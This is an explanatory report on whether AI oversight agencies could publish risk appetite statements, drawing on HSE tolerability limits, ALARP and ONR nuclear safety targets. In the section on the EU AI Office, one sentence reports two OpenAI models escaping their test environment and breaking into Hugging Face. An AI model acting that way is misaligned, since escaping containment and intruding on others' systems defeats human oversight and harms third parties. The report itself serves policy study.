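# Risk appetite statements for agencies that oversee advanced AI

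## What a risk appetite statement is and why an AI agency might publish one

A risk appetite statement is a document in which an organisation's leadership sets out which risks it will accept and how much of each. The practice is most developed in banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, international standard-setters pressed large banks to write such statements, and government departments and a few regulators have since adopted the practice. A regulator's position is unusual because the most serious risks it deals with fall on other people. Agencies that oversee advanced AI face the further difficulty that some of the harms they exist to prevent have never happened but could kill a great many people at once. Whether such an agency could put a number on the catastrophic risk it will tolerate, defend it and let auditors check it depends first on what the number would measure.

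### Risk, appetite and tolerance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether that effect is welcome or unwelcome. The level of a risk combines its likelihood with its consequences. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO's vocabulary unchanged. Safety engineers prefer the narrower definition in another standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrower definition priority for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) because protecting life comes first there. An AI agency needs both definitions. The narrow one covers harms such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, and the broad one also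 covers the agency's failure to spot the model's ability beforehand, which defeats the agency's objectives even if no one is then harmed.

ISO's vocabulary does not define catastrophic harm. In writing on AI, the term usually means death or serious injury to many people, or destruction on a similar scale, from a single event or a series of linked events. The threshold for "many" is a matter of choice, and the AI laws and company policies that set a number do not all use the same one.

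ISO defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guidance for departments and arm's-length bodies, makes each organisation's board responsible for setting it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) for banks. Under these principles, a bank's risk appetite must stay within its risk capacity, which is the most risk it could take on, given its resources, before it broke its regulatory and other obligations.

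Risk tolerance has a less settled meaning. ISO defines it as readiness to bear residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), for British civil servants, divided appetite into an optimal position, where an organisation aims to operate, and a tolerable position, where it is willing to operate. The government's *Orange Book* web page now describes that note as out of date, and the change log govukdiff (2026) dates its deletion to 29 July 2026. The Financial Stability Board avoided the confusion by not using the word tolerance. The distinction can matter for a bank, because a larger appetite may bring larger profits. A supervisor does not profit from the risk it leaves in place, and *Acting under uncertainty* (Balan and Zamil, 2026), a study of bank supervisors for the Financial Stability Institute, concludes that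 for supervisors the two terms set much the same limit.

The withdrawn British note was right that a statement must specify whether it covers risk before or after controls, and this applies to AI too. If an agency refused to accept any risk, before controls, that a model would help make a biological weapon, it would have to bar every model with the relevant knowledge. If it instead set its appetite for residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, it could allow such a model to be released with safeguards, provided somebody showed that the safeguards worked.

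### A limit, an appetite and a criterion

Discussions of "acceptable AI risk" conflate three things, and a figure that makes sense for one can make no sense for another.

A tolerability limit is the highest level of risk to people that a public authority will allow an activity to impose. It concerns harm to society, regardless of how well the regulator performs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, publishes such limits. For AI, a government might rule that all frontier development on its territory combined may carry no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people (the figure is invented). An agency could propose such a rule but would struggle to adopt it alone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, places decisions about which AI risks society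 should accept with the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

An institutional risk appetite is how much risk of failing at its own job an agency accepts, whether by missing a danger, acting late or intervening too much. Some bank supervisors publish one. Balan and Zamil call this risk "supervisory risk" in banking, and they include legal risk in it. A firm may sue a supervisor that acts early, and a supervisor that acts late may have to answer for neglecting its duty. An AI agency with few testers might accept overlooking a dangerous ability in one evaluation out of fifty and delaying one harmless release in ten. The statement should cover both errors, because with a given set of tests an agency usually reduces one by tolerating more of the other.

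An acceptance criterion is the test that a particular system or site must pass before it may proceed. An agency might, for example, let a company release a model only if a team of skilled biologists, given two weeks and full use of the model with its safeguards in place, fails to extract a workable recipe for a listed pathogen. Developers can try to show that they meet such a criterion with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer or operator writes the safety case, and the regulator judges whether the evidence supports the argument.

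Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. Every model can meet its acceptance criterion while the total risk exceeds the tolerability limit, because there are many models. An agency can keep within its institutional appetite, catching nearly everything it has the power to look for, while people bear an intolerable risk from models that developers trained abroad. An agency that says it expects to miss one dangerous ability in fifty is estimating how often testing fails, not agreeing to accept one catastrophe in fifty releases. Most missed abilities would never lead to a catastrophe.

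### What the numbers measure

Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that a particular person comes to harm. Societal risk is the chance of one event that harms many people. In a country of ten million, suppose one hazard kills one person every year and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Each causes one death a year on average and exposes the typical citizen to the same risk, one in ten million a year, so only a measure of societal risk distinguishes them. Bad medical advice from a chatbot resembles the first hazard, and an engineered pandemic resembles the second. An AI agency that set a limit only on individual risk would therefore leave out most of what worries people about advanced AI.

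Risk criteria also have to account for time. ISO defines a frequency as a number of events per unit of time, and a probability as a number from 0 to 1. A frequency per year suits a nuclear plant, which runs continuously, but an agency that approves AI models would mostly face single decisions about whether a company may release a model. If each approval carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, the agency grants *n* approvals a year and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's approvals is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *n* × *p* when *p* is small. With *p* at one in 10,000 and twenty approvals a year, the chance is about one in 500 for each year's approvals and just under 2% for a decade's. A criterion that looks strict for each model can therefore be loose for society as a whole, and it becomes looser as the agency approves more models. The agency would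 also have to specify the period that *p* covers, since a model whose weights anyone can download stays in circulation for years after the decision.

A risk appetite statement can be qualitative or quantitative. In a qualitative statement, an agency might declare a "very low" appetite for missing a danger of national scale. A quantitative statement sets a figure that someone can compare with an estimate or a count. The Financial Stability Board asks banks for both, and relies on words and indicators for risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. Banks can write these statements more easily because much of what they could lose is money, so a board can divide one total among its business lines and add the parts up again. The Government Finance Function conceded that public bodies find clear statements harder to write because they measure value in varied units and over different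 periods. An AI agency would have to weigh deaths against delayed products and its own credibility, with no agreed unit for the three.

### Who oversees advanced AI, and with what powers

Among the specialist bodies operating in late 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to force providers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and its fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattack and loss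 of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

The Office has begun to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

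Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, tests models and advises the government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to the commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap in British law.

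The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its independence is in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff reporting informally to a White House office. Federal testing of new models is voluntary for companies. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Authorities with wider duties, such as China's internet regulator and California's attorney general,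 act under their own laws.

None of the three specialist bodies appears to have published a risk appetite statement or a tolerability limit for AI. The evidence is strongest for Britain, where the Commons committee listed "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in the country's framework. That finding concerns harm to society and leaves open whether AISI has an appetite for its own failures. AISI's parent department ought to have some sort of risk appetite, since the Orange Book applies across central government. For the AI Office and CAISSI, the only evidence is that no such document is visible, which is weaker evidence because agencies do keep these documents private. The White House, for example, completed its framework for testing models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for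 testing AI models remains hidden*. The position of the other national institutes is even less clear.

### The case for a statement and the case against

An agency with limited staff accepts some chance of failure, whether or not it says so. When someone in a unit of 36 people decides which models to examine closely, they accept some risk from the rest. Balan and Zamil build their case on this point, arguing that when leaders leave their tolerance unstated, teams apply different standards, which drift over the years. A written statement would give staff a common boundary and give legislators a standard to hold the agency to after a failure. It would also show how the agency weighs missed dangers against needless intervention, and what follows from a small budget, so that the people who bear the risk could dispute the terms. The argument is persuasive, but the evidence behind it is thin. Balan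 and Zamil studied the frameworks of two authorities, partly by interviewing their senior officials, and Balan works for one of the two. Very few other bank supervisors have tried the idea.

The first objection is false precision. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, so an agency would have to enforce a limit of one in 100,000 using expert judgement and disputed models, though the limit would look certain in an official document. Companies might then focus on producing an estimate just under the limit. A published tolerance can also read as permission to cause harm. The Government Finance Function admitted that the idea of acceptable loss may be "difficult to reconcile with the nature of many public services", and few ministers would want to defend a statement that their agency accepts a small chance of mass death. The European Central Bank prefers the word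 "tolerance" to "appetite" for its bank supervisors, to make clear that they do not seek risk. Changing the word would help an AI agency less, because its critics would object to the number. Leaving the number out would avoid that objection but would not make anyone safer.

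## Britain's Health and Safety Executive: limits on risk and the ALARP duty

Since 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published numerical limits on the risk of death it will tolerate. Anyone who runs a hazardous activity also has a legal duty, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to keep reducing its risks until further reduction is not worth the cost. HSE regulates mostly through this duty. The limits matter in the few cases where a risk is so high that HSE will not consider arguments about cost.

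### From a planning inquiry to a general framework

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. He wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, but found that the public had too little information to understand how the regulator judged safety. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the general reader. Until then, many experts had thought risk figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and some believed that discussing them in public would only provoke objections.

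Michael Barnes QC examined the figures at the inquiry into another proposed station, Hinkley Point C, and suggested stricter ones. In its revised edition of 1992, HSE adopted some of his proposals and explained why it rejected the rest. It objected, for example, to his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. It argued that the average depends on who is counted, since a plant can lower it by including temporary staff or people who never go near radiation.

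HSE called a risk "acceptable" if people were prepared to take it more or less as it stood, and "tolerable" if they would live with it to gain some benefit, trusting that someone was controlling it and would reduce it further if possible. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach from nuclear power to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act. It divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the tolerable region, the activity may go ahead if the operator has made the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically. In the lowest, "broadly acceptable" region, HSE does not normally press for further precautions,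 although the operator must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

The regions combine the idea that everybody has a right to some minimum of protection with the idea that spending on safety should bear some relation to what it achieves. These ideas conflict when each is applied alone. In HSE's scheme, the right to protection sets the upper limit on risk, and the comparison of costs and benefits governs most decisions below it. Good engineering practice applies in every region.

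### Where the figures came from

HSE's limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. HSE based this on the risks that workers already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE conceded that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate precisely.

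HSE set the limit for members of the public at a tenth of the limit for workers, which is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year from any large industrial plant. It noted that this "as it happens" equalled the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes preferred 1 in 100,000, but HSE kept its limit for industry in general and adopted his figure only as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

The upper boundary of the broadly acceptable region is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, for both workers and the public. HSE compared this with the risk of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change how they live. In 2001 HSE added that this risk was very small compared with the overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

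All three figures are rounded to a power of ten and come from risks people already faced. That made them easy to explain, but it is a weak basis for a moral claim. A roofworker who needed the wages had not necessarily agreed that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was tolerable. The workers' limit also matched the risk in the most dangerous jobs in British industry, so hardly anyone breaches it. In 1999–2000 the death rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Averages like these can hide small groups at much greater risk, but HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them for the activities hardest to control.

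HSE set its limit for large accidents differently. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit derives from Canvey Island, a cluster of fuel and chemical installations on the Thames whose risks HSE had studied in detail. Parliament discussed the reports and, once the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE generalised from this decision by elected politicians about a real place.

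The source of the number of deaths is harder to trace. In 1992 HSE gave 1 in 5,000 as the chance of an accident at Canvey capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties. An appendix to the same document described a study of the transport of dangerous substances that had applied the same frequency to 500 deaths. By 2001 the figure was 50 deaths, and the passage introducing it cites Canvey without explaining the reduction. The change made the limit stricter, but an official could not defend the number 50 in court by citing Canvey alone. HSE also warned that the limit might not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

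### Graphs of accident frequency against deaths

Regulators usually show societal risk on an FN graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales go up in powers of ten. A site's possible accidents form a descending curve, and the regulator draws a straight line that the curve should stay below.

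The slope of that line expresses an attitude to large accidents. If it is minus one, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The equation is then F = C/N, where C is a constant, so accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people may cause as many deaths a year, on average, as those that kill between 10 and 100. A regulator who chooses this slope treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as no worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. A slope of minus two, with the equation F = C/N², builds in an extra aversion to large accidents, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

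HSE's 2001 document set a limit at only one point, 50 deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls by drawing a line through that point with a slope of minus one, so the maximum frequency fell tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Dutch policy on hazardous sites long used a slope of minus two, under which the maximum frequency fell a hundredfold for the same increase.

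| Deaths in one accident | British line (slope minus one) | Dutch guideline (slope minus two) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

At 1,000 deaths the Dutch figure is 10,000 times stricter than the British one. The steeper Dutch slope explains only part of the gap, because the Dutch line is already 100 times lower at ten deaths. The two lines were also used differently. Dutch authorities could depart from theirs if they gave reasons, while the British line marks the top of a region in which the operator must keep reducing the risk.

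HSE has not been consistent about whether to give extra weight to accidents with many deaths. In 1992 it referred to society's "known extra aversion" to such accidents, but the transport study it described made no adjustment for this. Later guidance told inspectors that research had cast doubt on including this aversion in risk calculations, and that they should rely on the average number of deaths a year. That average can be the same for one large accident as for many small ones.

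A limit for each site also does not restrict how many sites a country may have. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. It dropped this overall limit in 1992, arguing that it was better to limit the risk from each plant because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and decisions on new stations would come one at a time. The committee behind the transport study instead multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the tonnage that the whole of Britain handled, but could not decide whether the result was an intolerable level for the nation.

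Enforcement has been weaker for the risk of large accidents (societal risk) than for risks to individuals. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance, its policy was not to compel companies to reduce a risk that was high only on the societal measure. HSE asked them to take low-cost measures voluntarily and hoped they would do more when old plant needed replacing. The guidance described the top of the societal scale as "uncomfortably high" rather than intolerable.

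### Gross disproportion

These numbers are not in the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed in an underground collapse. It held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and could refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

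HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains how the gross disproportion test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the test, a company must adopt a measure even when it costs more than it is worth, unless the company can prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

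The Supreme Court cast doubt on the gross disproportion test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about knitting workers who had lost hearing through factory noise. Lord Mance, one of the majority, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. HSE's guidance still follows *Edwards*. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) cited Lord Mance's remark in support of a government taskforce's proposal to replace the test with plain proportionality.

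No court has said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. In 1992 HSE wrote that neither it nor industry had asked for a figure, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. Inspectors still need a guide, and UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives a formula under which a company may leave out a measure if the ratio of its costs to its benefits exceeds a "disproportion factor".

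HSE's nuclear inspectors start from the factors that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry, which are up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. Inspectors of chemical and other major hazard sites follow HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which sets a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, where a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Inspectors use professional judgement in between. The two sets of rules differ for a worker near the limit, who would get a factor of 3 under the first and 10 under the second.

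### A worked calculation

Suppose 100 workers each face a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death from a process that will run for another 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.2. A new safety system that halves the risk would avert 0.1 expected deaths.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* prices a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest covers financial losses such as lost output. The benefit of the system is therefore 0.1 × £2,264,000, or £226,400. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must install the system if it costs up to £679,200 and may refuse if it costs more.

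Economists infer the human part of such a price from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. It does not represent what anybody's life is worth. In 2001, when the value of preventing a death was about £1 million, HSE said this meant an average person would pay about £10 to lower a risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which would reduce the benefit to about £194,000 and the most the company must spend to about £583,000. The factor matters more than discounting. If the 100 people were neighbours of the plant instead of its workers, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would put them at the limit for the public, and a factor of 10 would raise the most the company must spend to £2,264,000 before discounting. The risk estimate matters just as much as the factor, because HSE warns its inspectors that accident frequencies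 may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

For this reason HSE does not let a company rely on such a calculation alone, or use one to justify falling short of established good practice. HSE also requires the company to subtract from the cost of a measure any savings it brings, such as less damage to equipment, and does not accept a shortage of money as an argument.

### Limits used as targets

Engineers who decide how reliable an automatic shutdown system must be usually study one accident at a time, but HSE's limit for an individual covers all the hazards that a person faces, and its limit for large accidents covers a whole site. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), who are safety consultants, say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often overlook this difference. They had also seen companies divide the limit for one person by the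 number of people exposed, or mix individual and societal risk in a single assessment. Similar sites with similar hazards were using targets that were sometimes orders of magnitude apart. Some companies may therefore have too little protection, while others are paying for equipment they do not need.

Stanley and colleagues propose to derive the targets from the FN graph. They would start from the middle of the tolerable region for an existing site and the edge of the broadly acceptable region for a new one, then divide by ten to allow for other possible accidents at the site. For an accident that kills one person, this gives a target of 1 in 10,000 a year at an existing site and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. They acknowledge that dividing by ten is a rule of thumb. Their evidence of misuse comes from their own consulting work, and they give no figures for how common the errors are.

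HSE had tried to prevent this. In 2001 it described its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it had said earlier that employers must do more than meet the limit. These statements are a fair defence of the framework, but they do not do much to stop engineers from copying a published number into company manuals without the qualifications.

### Risks imposed without consent

A deeper objection is that cost-benefit tests treat people's safety as something others may trade. People near a plant did not choose its risks and may get little in return. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers those who live nearby while people further away share the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether the winners from a project could compensate the losers, but does not require them to do so. HSE noted that the French power company EdF did offer cheaper electricity to people living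 near its nuclear stations. Some people go further and hold that certain hazards are morally unacceptable at any price.

HSE's main reply is that no benefit to others can justify a risk above the limit, and that below it, where trade-offs are allowed, the gross disproportion test still favours the people exposed. The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* gives a different defence of pricing deaths. Resources are limited, and if departments used the same evidence-based values, they would spend more where safety is cheap to improve and less where the benefits do not justify the cost.

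These replies address the complaint that cost-benefit analysis has no upper bound, but they do not show that the people exposed to a risk have consented to it. A neighbour who lives with a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year has not agreed to it, and the amount the operator must spend on that person's safety depends on what other people said they would pay for their own. HSE replies that society consents collectively, through public discussion and representative institutions. The limit for large accidents has some claim to collective consent, because ministers and Parliament considered Canvey. The limit for individual members of the public has a weaker claim, because HSE chose the factor of ten itself, although it invited comments on the result.

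### Uncertainty and hazards with no accident record

A risk has to be estimated before it can be compared with a limit. Even at Canvey, the estimates combined records of chemical accidents and component failures with a good deal of expert judgement, and HSE thought that some such figures might overstate the risk by up to a factor of ten. For nuclear stations, it worried about understating the risk. Calculations for the 1988 document put the chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million a year. HSE then allowed for human error and other factors that nobody could quantify, and concluded that the true figure was between that and 1 in 100,000.

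HSE also limited the reliability that designers could claim for software in a reactor's safety systems. Nobody can test a complex program on every possible combination of inputs, so in 1992 HSE regarded one failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure that anyone could justifiably claim. New British reactors had to have a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup to the software.

When uncertainty is too great for adjustments like these, HSE gives more attention to an event's consequences as its likelihood becomes harder to estimate. At the extreme, it assumes that the event will happen. If the consequences are uncertain too, it assumes particular consequences and plans for those. This cautious approach makes the numerical limits unusable, because an event assumed to be certain cannot be meaningfully compared with a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. Anyone who applied the framework to catastrophic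 harm from AI would run into this problem early.

The ALARP duty still works in such cases. For a new technology, HSE expects companies to follow existing good practice as far as it goes and then ask what more they could do, and it presumes they will do it. HSE tells inspectors of major hazard sites to invoke the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the science is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a precaution with confidence. The reason can come from evidence or from a plausible account of how the harm would come about. When both conditions hold, a company cannot refuse the precaution by arguing that nobody knows the odds.

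HSE can also place an activity in the unacceptable region without calculating a probability. It does so if it finds no controls it could trust to work, or if experts are satisfied with the controls but society, through its democratic processes, is not. It then considers a ban. HSE describes such cases as rare. In two of its examples, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control, and barred people under 18 from certain work with lead largely because of public concern. Both substances had already made people ill, so the examples are a weak precedent for banning something that has not yet harmed anyone.

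## Britain's nuclear regulator: numerical targets for judging safety cases

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. It follows HSE's risk policy, but its inspectors make narrower decisions than HSE's limits address, such as whether a proposed reactor is safe enough to build. ONR therefore turns the limits into nine numerical targets, which inspectors compare with the estimates in an operator's safety case. In 2025 a government taskforce argued that some of the targets were far too strict and that ministers, not the regulator, should decide what risk is tolerable. ONR has since proposed to relax several figures, but by early December 2026 the government had not published a definition of tolerable risk.

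### Two figures for each target

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a commentary by barristers. One requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Inspectors use ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which contains the nine targets, to help judge whether the safety case is adequate.

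Each target has two figures. Risks above the Basic Safety Level are unacceptable, and risks below the stricter Basic Safety Objective are broadly acceptable. Some targets limit the frequency of accidents or the risk of death, and others limit radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv).

| Target | What it limits | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
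| 2 | Average yearly dose to a group of such employees | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3 | Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| 4 | Dose off the site from a fault that the design must withstand | 1 to 100 mSv, higher for rarer faults | 0.01 mSv |
| 5 | Yearly risk of death from accidents, for a person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6 | Yearly frequency of any single accident that could give a person on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
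| 7 | Yearly risk of death from accidents, for a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 8 | Yearly frequency of accidents at one facility that could give a person off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 9 | Yearly frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Targets 1 and 4 have further figures for other people on the site. Targets 6 and 8 also cover smaller doses, for which ONR tolerates more frequent accidents. Under Target 8, for example, the Basic Safety Level for accidents that would give someone off the site between 0.1 and 1 mSv is one a year.

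ONR derived several of the accident figures by dividing up HSE's limits. It assumes that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 4% to a worker's risk of death, so a worker who received the legal maximum of 20 mSv would run a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000. HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, which left 2 in 10,000 for accidents. ONR halved this to 1 in 10,000 for Target 5 because accident risks to workers are difficult to estimate. ONR also allowed for several facilities on one site. A facility that just met every level in Target 8 would impose a risk of about 1 in 100,000 on the most exposed neighbour, a tenth of the risk tolerated from the whole site under Target 7. An AI agency that wanted its tests of individual models to be consistent with a national limit would have to divide that limit in a similar way, and do so again as the number of models grew.

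This kind of conversion is easy to get wrong. ONR at first applied the figures in Target 6 to all accidents at a facility combined. It later realised this was almost ten times stricter than its other guidance, so it kept the figures and applied them to each accident separately.

### What an inspector does with the figures

A new facility should at least meet every Basic Safety Level, so the levels are close to acceptance criteria for new plants. An old facility may miss one because its designers worked to earlier standards or its parts have deteriorated, and it then faces intense scrutiny. If the level is a legal limit, the operator must restore compliance. Otherwise, inspectors assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable and press the operator to find them, through new research if necessary. The operator may carry on only if it can show that nothing reasonably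 practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, and it needs a plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Inspectors also consider whether to shut the facility.

Between the two figures, inspectors apply the ALARP duty and the gross disproportion test much as HSE does.

Once a risk is below the Basic Safety Objective, ONR's inspectors need only check that the operator's argument is valid, because their time is better spent on higher risks. The operator must still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

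ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to get just under a target, since a small revision "does not make an unsafe situation safe". If an estimate only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of it. Operators also cannot justify a short period of high risk merely by averaging it over a longer one. Similar rules would partly protect an AI agency against companies that aimed for an estimate just below its limit, but only if its inspectors knew enough to challenge the calculation.

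### Accidents that kill 100 or more people

ONR's Target 9 limits the risk of catastrophic accidents across a whole site. It sets a Basic Safety Level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a Basic Safety Objective of 1 in 10 million a year. The Basic Safety Level goes back to Barnes's report on Hinkley Point C, from which HSE concluded that an accident causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. This level is ten times stricter than the criterion HSE later set for chemical sites.

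The death count includes eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, and ONR expects most of them to be from cancers caused by very low doses to very large populations. The operator counts deaths over 100 years and only within the United Kingdom, so it would not count deaths in France from fallout that drifted there. Counting only domestic deaths would suit an AI agency badly, because a pandemic or a self-spreading cyberattack would spread to other countries.

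Target 9 also treats an accident that kills 100 people the same as one that kills 10,000. ONR chose 100 deaths as a surrogate measure to also represent other consequences, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs, and did not intend it as a full account of the harm from a nuclear disaster.

Nobody can check a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year against experience. Operators estimate it through probabilistic risk assessment (ONR calls it probabilistic safety analysis), which combines the probabilities of the steps that lead to an accident. ONR wants operators to update the analysis with data from the plant throughout its life. EDF Energy's *Level 3 PSA* used this method to assess how often accidents at the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, might lead to more than 100 deaths. Such an assessment needs equipment failure rates, models of how radioactive material would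 escape, weather records and population data, whereas models of AI catastrophe have few comparable inputs.

### The 0.02 millisievert objective

The taskforce directed its most detailed criticism at the Basic Safety Objective in Target 3, which is 0.02 mSv a year for a member of the public. The figure comes from dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million a year, by the risk of death per unit of radiation. Radiation specialists estimate that each sievert of dose adds 5% to a person's risk of dying from cancer. The dose that corresponds to HSE's figure is therefore:

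0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

The calculation relies on the linear no-threshold model, under which risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. Scientists derive the risk per unit of dose mostly from much higher doses, so applying it here is an extrapolation. Evidence to the Hinkley Point C inquiry also gave ONR some practical support for the result, suggesting that new plants on undeveloped sites could reasonably achieve it.

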